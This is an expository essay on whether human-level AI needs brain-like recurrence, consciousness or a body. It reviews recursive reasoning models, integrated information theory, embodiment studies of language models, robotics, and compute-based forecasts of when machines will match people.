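Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, dropped the biological argument. Her Tiny Recursive Model has one two-layer network with up to 7 million weights. It stores a current answer and working notes, both as lists of numbers. The network updates the notes six times, uses them to update the answer once, and repeats. The model scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. It also solved 87.4 per cent of a set of very hard Sudokus, while HRM solved 55 per cent. When Jolicoeur-Martineau used separate networks for the notes and the answer, as in HRM, the Sudoku score fell to 82.4 per cent, even though the model had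 twice as many weights.

Feedback loops helped networks solve Sudoku when the loops let them revise an answer. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) compared five networks. HRM and two simpler transformers that repeatedly refined an answer all improved over 16 steps, and one of the simpler ones solved slightly more puzzles than HRM. A transformer that made a single pass did much worse. So did an older type of recurrent network, which looped through the squares in order but never went back over its solution.

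The two parts of HRM also don't have fixed roles as planner and worker. When Rodrigues and Kang swapped internal states between puzzles, they found that the developing solution was mainly in the slow part for Sudoku, but the fast part carried the developing path through a maze.

In another comparison, *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) reports results for several designs retrained on the same data and given the same tests. Separate fast and slow networks had no consistent advantage over a single shared network with the same number of weights. Looping helped much more on some tasks than on others. The best looping model solved 98.4 per cent of Sudokus, compared with 18.3 per cent for a model without loops. On ARC-AGI-1, the scores were 59.5 per cent with loops and 33.5 per cent without.

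Other results suggest that working at two speeds may be useful after all. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) used a single state and a single loop, and beat the Tiny Recursive Model by 3.8 points on Sudoku. But they had to make some of the numbers in that state change more slowly than others, and read the answer only from the slow ones. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's tests, a single state without slow numbers had solved only 71.9 per cent of the puzzles. Glass and colleagues think the slow numbers help by making it harder for the network to memorise its training puzzles.

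HRM's developers have also applied their design to language. In *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a two-speed model with a billion weights scores 60.7 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 53.2 for an ordinary transformer of the same size trained with the same amount of computation. *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (Han, 2026), an independent study, found a much larger gap between two kinds of loop, with a perplexity of about 65 for a two-speed loop and about 2,000 for a uniform one. A perplexity that high suggests that something went wrong in training, especially as the uniformly looped transformer in *HRM-Text* learned normally. Han's two-speed model still did slightly worse than an ordinary transformer under matched settings.

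In *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026) added an intermediate speed to several of these designs and found no consistent benefit, but they trained the networks too little to settle whether it helps.

If using two speeds does turn out to help, neuroscience will deserve some credit for the idea, but that would fall far short of proving the critics right. All these networks run on ordinary digital chips, and they take from the brain only a schedule for updating lists of numbers. Repetition clearly matters for problems like Sudoku, but language models can get it by writing text, and nobody has shown that reasoning needs the brain's wiring.

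Ge and colleagues wonder whether HRM is really recurrent or just works like a very deep one-way network. An engineer can turn any loop that runs a known number of times into a longer chain, with one copy of the network for each round, and get the same output. Both versions solve a puzzle equally well, but the difference between them matters a great deal according to one theory of consciousness.

### What integrated information measures

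Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004, starts with the properties of experience. According to the theory, every experience is a single whole and is specific, meaning that it is this experience and no other. From properties like these, supporters derive requirements for any physical system that could be conscious. The main requirement is that the system's parts affect one another so thoroughly that any division of the system would lose something. The theory's measure, Φ (the Greek letter phi), depends on how much the least damaging division would lose.

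Two units, A and B, are enough to show the idea. Each can be on or off, and at every tick of a clock each copies the other's last state. If A is on and B is off, then at the next tick A will be off and B on. If the connection from A to B is cut and a coin toss decides B's state instead, B's next state is no longer certain, and one bit of information is lost. Cutting the connection from B to A loses the same amount. Because any division loses information, the pair counts as a whole.

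Suppose instead that B copies A, while A takes its state from outside and ignores B. Cutting whatever runs from B to A now costs nothing, because nothing runs that way. The pair is really two separate things, and its Φ is zero. The same is true of every system whose signals only move forward. (A full calculation also has to consider causes as well as effects, every way of dividing the system and every group of units within it. This is so laborious that nobody can calculate Φ for a brain.)

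Two systems can therefore behave identically but have different values of Φ. Campero and colleagues reproduce an example with three networks, each made of three on/off units, that all count their inputs and give a signal at every eighth. One has a high Φ, another with different connections has a lower Φ, and the third splits into two smaller pieces with very little Φ.

### Simulating a system without its consciousness

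In 2024, Graham Findlay, Tononi and colleagues applied integrated information theory to computers. They designed a simple stored-program computer out of on/off units and had it exactly simulate the behavior of a much smaller network of such units. But the computer's physical connections differed from the network's, because it needed a clock, a memory and circuits for fetching instructions. By the theory's measure of integration, Φ, the small network was a unified whole, while the computer broke up into many fragments, each with a low Φ. This held regardless of which network the computer simulated. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a digital computer might simulate a person's brain down to the neurons, and behave as she does, without having her experience.

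The philosopher David Chalmers asked why the simulated network shouldn't count as a system in its own right. After all, supporters of the theory look for the level of description at which Φ is highest, and one could describe the computer at the level of the simulated units. Campero and colleagues explain that Φ stays low at that level too, because the simulated units affect one another only through shared hardware such as the processor.

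This is a stronger claim about feedback than any of the work on puzzles supports, but it doesn't support the critics' argument about intelligence. Findlay and colleagues consider it a real possibility that a computer could equal a person at everything while experiencing little or nothing. By their theory, a silicon chip with the right physical connections could also be conscious, even if it wasn't very intelligent.

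### The unfolding argument

Adrien Doerig, Aaron Schurger, Kathryn Hess and Michael Herzog turned this freedom from behaviour against the theory in 2019. They used the fact that an engineer can unfold a loop into a one-way chain:

1. Scientists who study consciousness have to rely on what people say and do, such as pressing a button when they see a light.
2. For any network with feedback, there is a one-way network that gives the same responses to the same inputs over a given period.
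3. No experiment that relies on responses can tell the two apart.
4. Measurements of brain activity can't decide the matter by themselves, because researchers need people's reports to find out which activity goes with consciousness.

If the unfolded network's reports count as evidence of consciousness, the network is conscious and the theory's Φ of zero for it is wrong. If they don't count, no experiment can show whether the theory is right about the network. Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory is either false or unscientific, and that the same is true of every theory that ties consciousness to the pattern of physical causes instead of to what a system does.

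Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Thomas Andrillon and Andrew Haun replied in 2020 that the argument treats behaviour as the only evidence, when each of us also knows our own experience directly. They said researchers can study which brain structures go with which experiences in people, and extrapolate to systems whose reports they have no reason to trust. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig answered in 2022 that this doesn't help, because an unfolded copy of a supporter of the theory would appeal to its own experience in the same words.

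Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel argued in 2021 that the same problem arises for any theory in which the supposed source of consciousness can change while the reports stay the same. If neither can change without the other, the theory has a different problem, because no experiment could show a mismatch between them. Because the problem is so general, the unfolding argument is less damaging to integrated information theory in particular, but there is still no way to test the theory's conclusion about computers.

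The unfolded version of a brain would be too large to build. If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons could change every millisecond, unfolding one minute of its activity would take 60,000 copies of the brain, or about 5 quadrillion neurons. Supporters use this kind of need for extra neurons to explain why intelligence and consciousness go together in animals. In computer simulations, simple artificial creatures that evolve under limits on energy and wiring tend to develop integrated networks, which do more with fewer parts. Like Chirimuuta's argument about energy, this explanation attributes a feature of brains to a shortage that engineers don't face to the same degree.

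### The dispute over the theory's standing

Supporters of integrated information theory have some evidence from brains. The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons, but people can lose it and remain conscious. The theory's explanation is that the cerebellum consists largely of separate circuits with little feedback between them, while the cortex is full of two-way connections. Researchers influenced by the theory have also developed a test for consciousness in unresponsive patients, in which they send a magnetic pulse into the cortex and record the response. In people who are awake, the response spreads widely and varies from place to place, but in deep sleep it stays local and soon dies away. The test is a good indicator of consciousness in people, but it doesn't measure Φ, and other theories could explain its success.

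In 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter that called the theory pseudoscience. They objected that media reports had presented it as well tested when nobody had tested its central claims. *Nature Neuroscience* published a version of their case in 2025, with a reply by Tononi and his colleagues. Some scientists who reject the theory thought the label was unfair, because the theory's supporters make predictions that can fail.

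One prediction of integrated information theory seems to have failed in a 2025 study by the Cogitate Consortium, which tested the theory against a rival using predictions both sides had agreed on in advance. Areas at the back of the cortex carried information about what people were seeing, as the theory's supporters expected, but the researchers didn't find the lasting synchrony between those areas that the theory also predicts. Its supporters answer that too few electrodes covered the early visual areas for a fair test.

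The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had raised a more basic objection in 2014. He showed that a large, regular grid of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing that anyone would call intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious, which most people will probably find hard to believe. Whether or not he is right, the example also separates the question of consciousness from that of intelligence, because the theory attributes a great deal of consciousness to something with no intelligence.

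### Storms and living cells

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle drew attention to the difference between simulating something and realising it. He remarked that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched, and he saw no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand. In his best-known example, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand them.

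Functionalists usually reply that the man is only one component, and that the whole system of man, rules and notes understands Chinese. They add that consciousness may be like addition, which a simulated calculator really performs, and that Searle's comparison doesn't show otherwise. Campero and colleagues find it unclear whether Searle was attacking only programs that follow explicit rules for symbols, or any kind of computation, including neural networks. In either case, he grants that the room gives perfect answers, so his argument can't show that a machine would give worse ones.

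In 2025, the neuroscientist Anil Seth defended a related view, using Searle's term *biological naturalism*. Seth thinks that consciousness probably depends on being alive. In his account, the brain's most basic task is to keep the body going by constantly predicting and adjusting things like heart rate and blood chemistry, and emotions and the sense of being a self are what this regulation feels like. The regulation extends down to individual cells, which have to keep rebuilding themselves to survive, while a computer program has nothing comparable to maintain. Like Milinkovic and Aru, Seth doubts that anyone can separate what a brain does from what it is made of. He considers conscious AI unlikely on the present path, but more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things.

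A functionalist can answer that machines can also regulate themselves. A robot that has to keep its battery charged and its motors cool must predict and adjust its own state. Seth would then need to explain why the regulation has to involve living cells.

In a more general argument, Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that affect the neighbouring cells in exactly the same way. Her behaviour never changes, so she still says that she sees red as vividly as before. If her experience were fading, she would be badly wrong about her own mind while reasoning perfectly well, which Chalmers finds very implausible. Seth could reply that no chip would have all of a living neuron's effects, because so much of the neuron's chemistry affects its neighbours. A supporter of integrated information theory could accept that her words would stay the same but deny that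 this is any evidence about her experience.

To use any of these views against human-level AI, a critic would need to add the premise that nothing can be intelligent without being conscious. Several careful studies of people give this premise some support. Participants who reported seeing nothing at all of a briefly flashed picture also did no better than chance at identifying it. But these studies only tested human brains, and the theories themselves give a reason not to extend the finding to machines. By the measure that Findlay and colleagues used, the computers that now win medals at mathematical olympiads have almost no consciousness, so anyone who accepts that result must also accept that a system can do difficult intellectual work with almost none.

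## What language models know without a body

The critics also say that intelligence needs a body. They could mean that a mind needs a body to learn concepts, to keep using them, or only to do physical things, such as folding a shirt. Language models are a good test of the claim about learning because they have never had a body. The best evidence on the claim about use comes from people who lack a sense or a limb, and the best evidence on the claim about action comes from robots.

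### Harnad, Brooks and Chemero

The best-known version of the claim about learning is the *symbol grounding problem*, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in 1990. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes his example of a Chinese dictionary. If you know no Chinese and have only a dictionary written in Chinese, every definition leads you to more characters and never to the things they stand for. Harnad thought a program that only manipulates symbols is in the same position.

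Harnad's solution was to connect a few basic words to the senses. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains that a system would first learn to tell sensory inputs apart and sort them into categories, whose names would be its basic words. It could then learn other words by combining these. In Harnad's example, someone who knows horses and stripes by sight can learn what a zebra is from being told that it looks like a horse with stripes.

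This solution requires senses, but not a living body. Harnad called the sensory stage analogue because it preserves the shape of the input, but a digital photograph does that too. His argument was also about symbolic AI, whereas language models learn from patterns in text instead of from definitions. *Language writ large* (2025), his dialogue with ChatGPT, maintains that they still have no grounding at all, and suggests that constraints within language may explain why they do so well without it. If he is right, grounding may be necessary for meaning, but performance depends on it less than one would have expected in 1990.

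In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that researchers build complete but simple creatures and improve them step by step. His robots ran many simple activities in parallel, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, each connected directly to the world, instead of passing information from a perception module to a reasoning module. They moved around ordinary offices without supervision. Brooks pointed out that evolution took far longer to produce animals that could move and perceive than to get from there to language and expert knowledge, and inferred that moving and perceiving were the hard part.

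*Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argued that robots were neither necessary nor sufficient for AI research, and that programs could act in software environments such as operating systems and databases instead. The argument has held up well so far. Today's agents work in such environments, and the models that win olympiad medals didn't develop out of mobile robots.

The philosopher Anthony Chemero makes a different argument, which critics of AI should cite with care. In *LLMs differ from human cognition because they are not embodied*, Chemero (2023) defines intelligence as the ability to solve complex and cognitively demanding problems, and says that computers clearly have it. He argues that a science of human cognition has to study people as social animals with bodies, and that language models can't replace it. He also told the University of Cincinnati, in *AI not intelligent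 like its maker* (2023), that the models don't know the meaning of what they say. *Large Models of What?* (2024) similarly contrasts what language models do with the way people take part in language, as living beings who can be harmed. These claims are all compatible with a language model outperforming people on cognitive tasks.

### Asking a model about the smell of a flower

If people learn concepts through their bodies, a language model's concepts should differ most from ours for things we learn about mainly through the body. Xu, Peng and colleagues tested this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025) by giving models questionnaires that psychologists had given to thousands of people.

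One set of ratings, the Glasgow Norms, covers 5,553 English words. People rated each word's meaning on seven general features, including how pleasant, exciting, concrete and easy to imagine it is. They rated excitement, for example, from 1 (very unarousing) to 9 (very arousing). For the other set, the Lancaster Norms, people rated from 0 to 5 how strongly they experience a thing through each of six senses, including the sense of the body's internal state, and through actions with each of five parts of the body. The two sets share about 4,442 words.

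The researchers tested two models trained only on text, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and two also trained on images, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. At first the models kept responding that they had no body and couldn't experience anything, so the researchers changed the question from how much "you" experience a thing to how much "human beings" do.

No two people give exactly the same ratings, so the fair test is whether a model agrees with people as closely as they agree with each other. GPT-4 met this standard for all seven general features, four of the six senses and two of the five body parts. GPT-3.5 met it for four general features, Gemini for three and PaLM for two, but none of these three models met it for any sense or body part.

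*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports some of the correlations. A correlation of 1 would mean a model and the average person put the words in the same order, and 0 would mean the two orders were unrelated. Both OpenAI models scored above 0.90 on how pleasant a word is. GPT-3.5 scored 0.38 and GPT-4 scored 0.58 on how much people experience something with their feet and legs.

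Training on images seems to have helped. The correlation with people on visual experience rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4. Across all 18 features, GPT-4 improved most on those that people associate most closely with sight. This association accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, compared with 26 per cent for Gemini's improvement over PaLM. GPT-4 probably differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways that OpenAI hasn't disclosed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of images. GPT-4's responses about touch also agreed with people's, although it has no sense of touch. Xu and colleagues suggest that knowledge from one sense can spread to related ones, and that partial access to the senses might be enough for much of human experience.

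They offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. People may seldom describe their movements in writing, or concepts of movement may depend on having a body. If the first is right, the models lack data, which developers could fix. The second explanation would support the critics.

### Newer models

These models are now old. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, ran a similar test on 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated 751 nouns from 1 to 7 on 14 scales, five of which were about the senses. On those five, Opus 4.6's ratings had an average correlation of 0.87 with people's ratings, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's had 0.88. Size made a large difference, with Google's open model Gemma 3 scoring −0.09 with 4 billion weights and 0.70 with 27 billion.

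The best model scored an average of 0.76 across all 14 scales. Chlapanis and colleagues put the expected agreement between two groups of people at 0.89 in one part of their paper and 0.78 in another, so the best model was either somewhat below the human level or almost at it.

Movement was still the weak point, though the study measured it with only one scale. Opus 4.6 scored 0.39 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.12, but a Gemma model with 12 billion weights scored 0.69. None of these models has a body, so the lack of one can't explain why Gemma did so much better than Gemini, a larger model from the same company. The question on the scale was whether "I" relate a word to self-motion, and the models may have interpreted that differently.

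A little training can also close much of the gap. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on people's sensory and movement ratings of about 2,400 English words. They then compared which words the model and people treated as similar, using words whose ratings it hadn't seen. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Another copy, trained only on Dutch sensory ratings, also improved on English words and even on movement, where its correlation rose from 0.11 to 0.35.

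This favours the explanation that the model lacked data, since the researchers added only numbers. But the numbers came from people with bodies, and the model may have learned how people fill in the questionnaire without learning much about movement. A copy trained on the same kind of information in question-and-answer form hardly improved at giving ratings, which suggests that what the models learned was tied to the format.

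Chlapanis and colleagues found a much larger difference when they let the models answer freely. They gave each model 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind. For "art", a person might mention a colourful painting or a feeling of awe. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories (the senses and movement, feelings and inner states, social matters, and associations with other words) and compared how often each category came up for each noun. The best model's answers had an average correlation of 0.37 with people's, whereas two groups of people would reach about 0.97. The models gave more associations with other words than people did, and fewer feelings. Larger models did no better, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

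A model that can rate how emotional a word is when asked, but seldom mentions emotion otherwise, evidently has the knowledge but doesn't use it as people do. This difference fits Chemero's view that language models are poor models of human thinking, but it doesn't show that they think worse. A person who associates "justice" with a statue isn't better at law than one who associates it with "fairness". None of these studies tested whether the differences cause models to fail at any cognitive task.

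### What people born blind know about colour

Long before language models, philosophers asked what someone could know about colour without seeing it. In 2019, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared what sighted people and people blind from birth know about how animals look. The participants ordered animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups largely agreed about everything except colour. One of the smaller differences, according to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, was that only the sighted group judged bears to be larger than cows, though both groups said that elephants and rhinos are larger than either.

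The disagreement about colour is surprising, because colour is the easiest of these features to put into words. If blind people learned about appearance by remembering what others told them, they should have done best on colour. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. If you know that a bat is a mammal, for example, you can infer that it has fur.

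Molly Lewis and two colleagues replied in the same year that blind people might also learn a good deal from which words tend to occur together, without anyone stating the facts. They showed that a simple computer model of these patterns contained much of the same knowledge about animals. Language models learn from the same kind of evidence and have far more of it than any person.

People can understand colour even when they lack some facts about it. In a 2021 study, Kim, Bedny and others found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to know an object's usual colour, but reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups thought two examples of a natural kind, such as two gems, were more likely to share a colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations.

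Other differences also seem to reflect experience. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025) reports that blind people made fewer gestures than sighted people for animals and for objects too large to handle, but about as many for objects they could pick up. The blind participants also listed fewer perceptual features of animals.

This evidence counts against the view that each concept needs its own sense, but it is a poor test of whether a mind needs a body. A blind person can still feel the shape of a cup and judge the size of a room by walking across it. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* calls such properties *remappable*, because people can learn them through more than one sense. In the 1980s, the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind three-year-old who had learned through touch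 what looking is for, and who raised her hands when someone told her to "look up".

People born without arms provide a more direct test of the claim that we use our bodies to understand actions. Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza reported in 2016 that five such people recognised and interpreted other people's hand actions as well as people with arms did. Stephen Hawking's case also counts against this claim, because he continued to do physics long after he could no longer move. However, Xu and colleagues cite evidence that damage to the motor cortex, which controls movement, makes it harder to process action words. This suggests that the brain uses some of the same tissue to move and to understand words for movement. But people with this damage still have bodies, and people born without arms may have an intact motor cortex, so the evidence is more useful for understanding how the brain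 is organised than for deciding whether thinking needs limbs.

### Moravec's paradox

A machine needs some kind of body to fold a shirt, but even machines with bodies are still bad at it. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer play draughts or take an intelligence test as well as an adult, and very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. This is known as *Moravec's paradox*. Like Brooks, he explained it by evolution. Our ancestors had hundreds of millions of years to get good at seeing and moving, so these skills feel effortless and we overlook how complex they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, and we find it hard because we aren't very good at it.

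Moravec was describing how hard different abilities are to engineer, though his paradox is often cited as a limit on digital machines. Computers beat people at chess long before any robot could tidy a kitchen, roughly as the paradox predicts. Someone who believed, as Hubert Dreyfus did, that the mind develops out of bodily skill would have expected machines to acquire physical skill before reasoning, or not to reason at all.

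Recent robots use language models to make up for some of their lack of experience. Google DeepMind's RT-2, introduced in 2023, is a model trained on text and images from the web and then on recorded robot movements as well. It outputs movements in much the same way as words, by choosing one of 256 values for each part of a movement. When asked to pick up an extinct animal, it could choose a toy dinosaur, although its robot training data contained no mention of extinction. It succeeded 62 per cent of the time in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32 per cent for an earlier model without the web training.

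Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, took this further in 2025 with a model called π0.5, which controls a wheeled robot with two arms. Its developers tried it in homes that weren't in its training data, where it put dishes in the sink, put clothes in a laundry basket and made beds. It had learned from about 400 hours of robots doing housework in about 100 homes, and from much more data from other robots and the web. The housework data made up less than 3 per cent of the examples in the first stage of training.

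The model improved as its developers trained it on more homes. With about 100 homes, it did roughly as well in a new home as a version that had trained in that home. The company ran these tests itself and gave credit for each completed step of a task, and the robot still made many mistakes. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tried a related model from the company on their own robot arm. They found that it could do some simple tasks without further training, but it often failed and sometimes froze partway through.

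### Missing data or the wrong kind of machine

The steady improvement with more homes fits the idea that robots mainly lack data. The web contains trillions of words but very few recordings of the forces and joint movements involved in making a bed. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day gets 400 hours of experience in about five weeks, most of it spent moving and touching things. Robots also have worse bodies than she does. Most robot hands have far fewer touch sensors than a human hand, and a better computer won't help a robot feel a cup slipping if nothing in its fingers detects the movement.

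The child still seems to learn much more from each hour, perhaps partly because she starts with an evolved brain and body. Researchers don't know how much of that head start a robot can replace with web data or simulated practice, so it is too early to say that more recordings alone will be enough.

But digital computers already run these robots. Sensors turn light and pressure into numbers, a program calculates what to do next, and motors turn the results into movement. Even if a machine needed a body to become as intelligent as a person, we could give a digital computer a body rather than replace it with an analog one.

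A critic could answer that a robot has the wrong kind of body. *Large Models of What?* argues that people's words and actions matter to them because they are alive and things can go badly for them. On this view, a robot has nothing at stake when it drops a plate. That may affect whether a robot means what it says. To show that it also limits what a robot can do, the critic would have to find failures that better sensors and more practice don't fix.

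## Forecasts of machines surpassing people, with and without the brain as yardstick

When machines will surpass people depends partly on whether robots need more practice or a different kind of body, and on whether the critics' other claims are right. Some critics may expect digital machines to improve for a while and then stop short of people, which would leave no date to forecast. A more cautious critic may think a digital machine could match people but would need far more computing power than the forecasters assume, which would make the date later. Someone who thinks mainly about the body may expect machines to surpass people at law and physics long before they can make a bed.

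For a long time, the best-known forecasters estimated how much computing the brain does and predicted when machines would match it, so their dates would be too early if the brain does more than they estimated. Most newer forecasts extend trends in what machines can already do and rely little on comparisons with the brain.

### How much computing a brain does

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need about a billion calculations a second to match the retina. He multiplied this by ten thousand for the whole brain, which gave 10¹³ calculations a second, and extended the trend in computer speeds to forecast human-level AI by about 2010. Supercomputers passed 10¹³ by 2002, but there was still no human-level AI in 2010.

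The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a higher figure, 10¹⁶ calculations a second, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by around 2020, and machines to match people by 2029. Hardware improved more slowly than he expected. Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) reports that NVIDIA's V100 chip did about 10¹⁴ calculations a second for roughly $10,000, so $1,000 bought about a thousandth of the computing Kurzweil had predicted. But his date for human-level AI is now close to some serious forecasts.

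The hardware Moravec predicted arrived early, but without the AI he expected. Kurzweil's hardware arrived late, though AI may still arrive by the date he forecast. Neither outcome is evidence that machines become intelligent when they reach the brain's speed.

Carlsmith made the most thorough estimate of that speed, for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), after consulting more than 30 experts. He counts in FLOP/s, or arithmetic operations per second. His main method adds up what a model of the brain would have to calculate. Take the number of synapses, the spikes each receives per second, and the operations needed to work out the effect of each spike:

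(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵) × (0.1 to 1) × (1 to 100) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The top of the range allows for complicated synapses and for learning. Calculating when each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons fires takes a similar amount of computation, at 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron.

Carlsmith also tried scaling up from artificial networks that recognise images. That gave roughly the same range, but he trusts it less because nobody knows what share of the visual cortex's work such a network does, and he suggests the question may not have a clear answer.

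A third method starts from the minimum energy needed to erase information. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Most of the experts he asked thought that matching the brain would take fewer FLOP/s than that, though no physical law guarantees it, since a calculation needn't erase anything.

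Carlsmith concludes that it is more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10 per cent. He warns that the evidence is far from conclusive, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

Carlsmith assumes that a powerful enough computer could do any cognitive task a brain can, though not that the brain itself works like a computer, so the critics' points affect only his estimate of how much computation is needed. He thinks the electric fields in Earl Miller's theory of brain waves would add little. They typically shift a neuron's voltage by less than half a millivolt, while a neuron needs a shift of about 15 millivolts to fire, and because they act on groups of cells, modeling them may take little computation. Dendrites could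 add much more. David Beniaguev's artificial model of one cortical neuron uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, so modeling 10¹¹ neurons this way would take 10²¹ FLOP/s. A smaller network that later imitated the same cell has nearly 200 times fewer parameters, which would reduce the total to around 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

### Training a brain-sized network

By 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could do about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is above Carlsmith's main range. Human-level AI could already have existed by then if speed were all that mattered, but developers must first train a network, and training takes far more computing than running it once.

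Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra therefore estimated how much computing training would take. Her 2020 model, usually called Bio Anchors, forecasts *transformative AI*, roughly AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As Epoch AI, a research institute, explains, she treated the brain as proof that some amount of computing is enough to train a general intelligence, and considered six guesses at the amount. One is all the computing that nervous systems have done since the first neurons evolved. Another is the computing a single brain does while growing up, which Cotra took to last 32 years. That is about 10⁹ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s it comes to 10²⁴ operations, only about three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

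Three more guesses assume a network that takes about as much computing to run as a brain, and use trends in machine learning to estimate how much training it would need. They differ in how long the network has to act before it gets feedback on its performance. A network that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, while one that learns to run a company might have to act for months, so each lesson would take correspondingly more computing.

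Cotra weighted the guesses and calculated when developers could afford the resulting amount of computing, given trends in spending, chip prices and *algorithmic progress* (improvements in method that achieve the same result with less computing). *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) reports that this calculation gave a median of about 2050, with a 15 per cent chance by 2036. The median depended heavily on her assumptions. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists it as 2040 under aggressive assumptions and 2090 under conservative ones.

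Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 blog post, compares Cotra's model with what happened. Cotra was about right on spending and chip prices, but she expected methods to improve by about 30 per cent a year, and the actual figure was about 200 per cent. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed for a fixed result fell 44-fold in seven years. She assumed that progress on transformative AI would be slower, but it was faster, apparently because researchers had more left to improve at the frontier than on an old, easy task.

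With the smaller errors included, *effective computing* (computing power multiplied by the gain from better methods) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. This matters greatly because the increases in her model are so large. A trillion-fold increase, for example, would take about 12 years at the faster rate instead of 22. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended the model to let AI speed up its own development, and his forecast was 2043. When John Crox reran Davidson's version in 2025 with measured growth rates, the forecast was 2030.

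That doesn't prove the brain was a good yardstick, since 2030 is itself a forecast. One guess, to which Cotra gave little weight, has already failed. Outside estimates put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, well above 10²⁴ operations, and GPT-4 did not transform the world. If Carlsmith's central figure is right, critics can fairly take this as a sign that a child gets more out of each calculation than a language model does.

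### What a costlier brain does to the date

Suppose the critics are right that Carlsmith's central figure is too low. If machines need *R* times as much computing as a forecaster assumed, and the leading machines grow *g*-fold a year, the delay in years is

log *R* / log *g*.

Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (April 2025) that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, if the brain needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s rather than 10¹⁵, a hundredfold increase, the computing power to match it arrives about 5 years later. If it needs 10²¹, a millionfold increase, the delay is about 15 years.

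This assumes that computing power is the only limit and that it keeps growing at the same rate. That growth is unlikely to last 15 years. Pilz and colleagues also found that the electrical power these machines draw doubles every year, and 15 doublings would multiply it by about 33,000.

The delay is also longer in a model like Cotra's, because a bigger network needs more training data. If the data grow in proportion, a network 100 times as large takes 10,000 times as much computing to train, which means a delay of 10 years. A network a million times as large means a delay of 30 years. Better methods shorten these delays: if effective computing grows 10.7-fold a year, developers make up a factor of 10,000 in about four years. The argument that matching the brain takes more computing can therefore move a brain-based forecast by a few years to a few decades, but it can't show that machines will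 never surpass people.

### Brakes and paradigm shifts

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves objected in 2011 that Kurzweil had counted on hardware and underestimated how hard it is to understand the mind. They argued that the more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more special cases they find and the more elaborate their theories have to become, an effect they called the *complexity brake*. Kurzweil answered that the brain's design can't be that complicated, because the genome holds only about 50 million bytes once repetitions are removed. But a short set of instructions can produce a system that is very hard to understand.

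The complexity brake describes neuroscience well, as the unfinished attempts to simulate a worm show. Carlsmith mentions an even more discouraging result from 2017, when Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 1970s microprocessor. Engineers understand that device completely, but the methods didn't reveal how it processes information.

AI developers, however, trained networks without waiting for an explanation of the brain, and they don't fully understand those networks either. Allen and Greaves were therefore wrong, at least about language models, to assume that people had to understand intelligence before they could build it.

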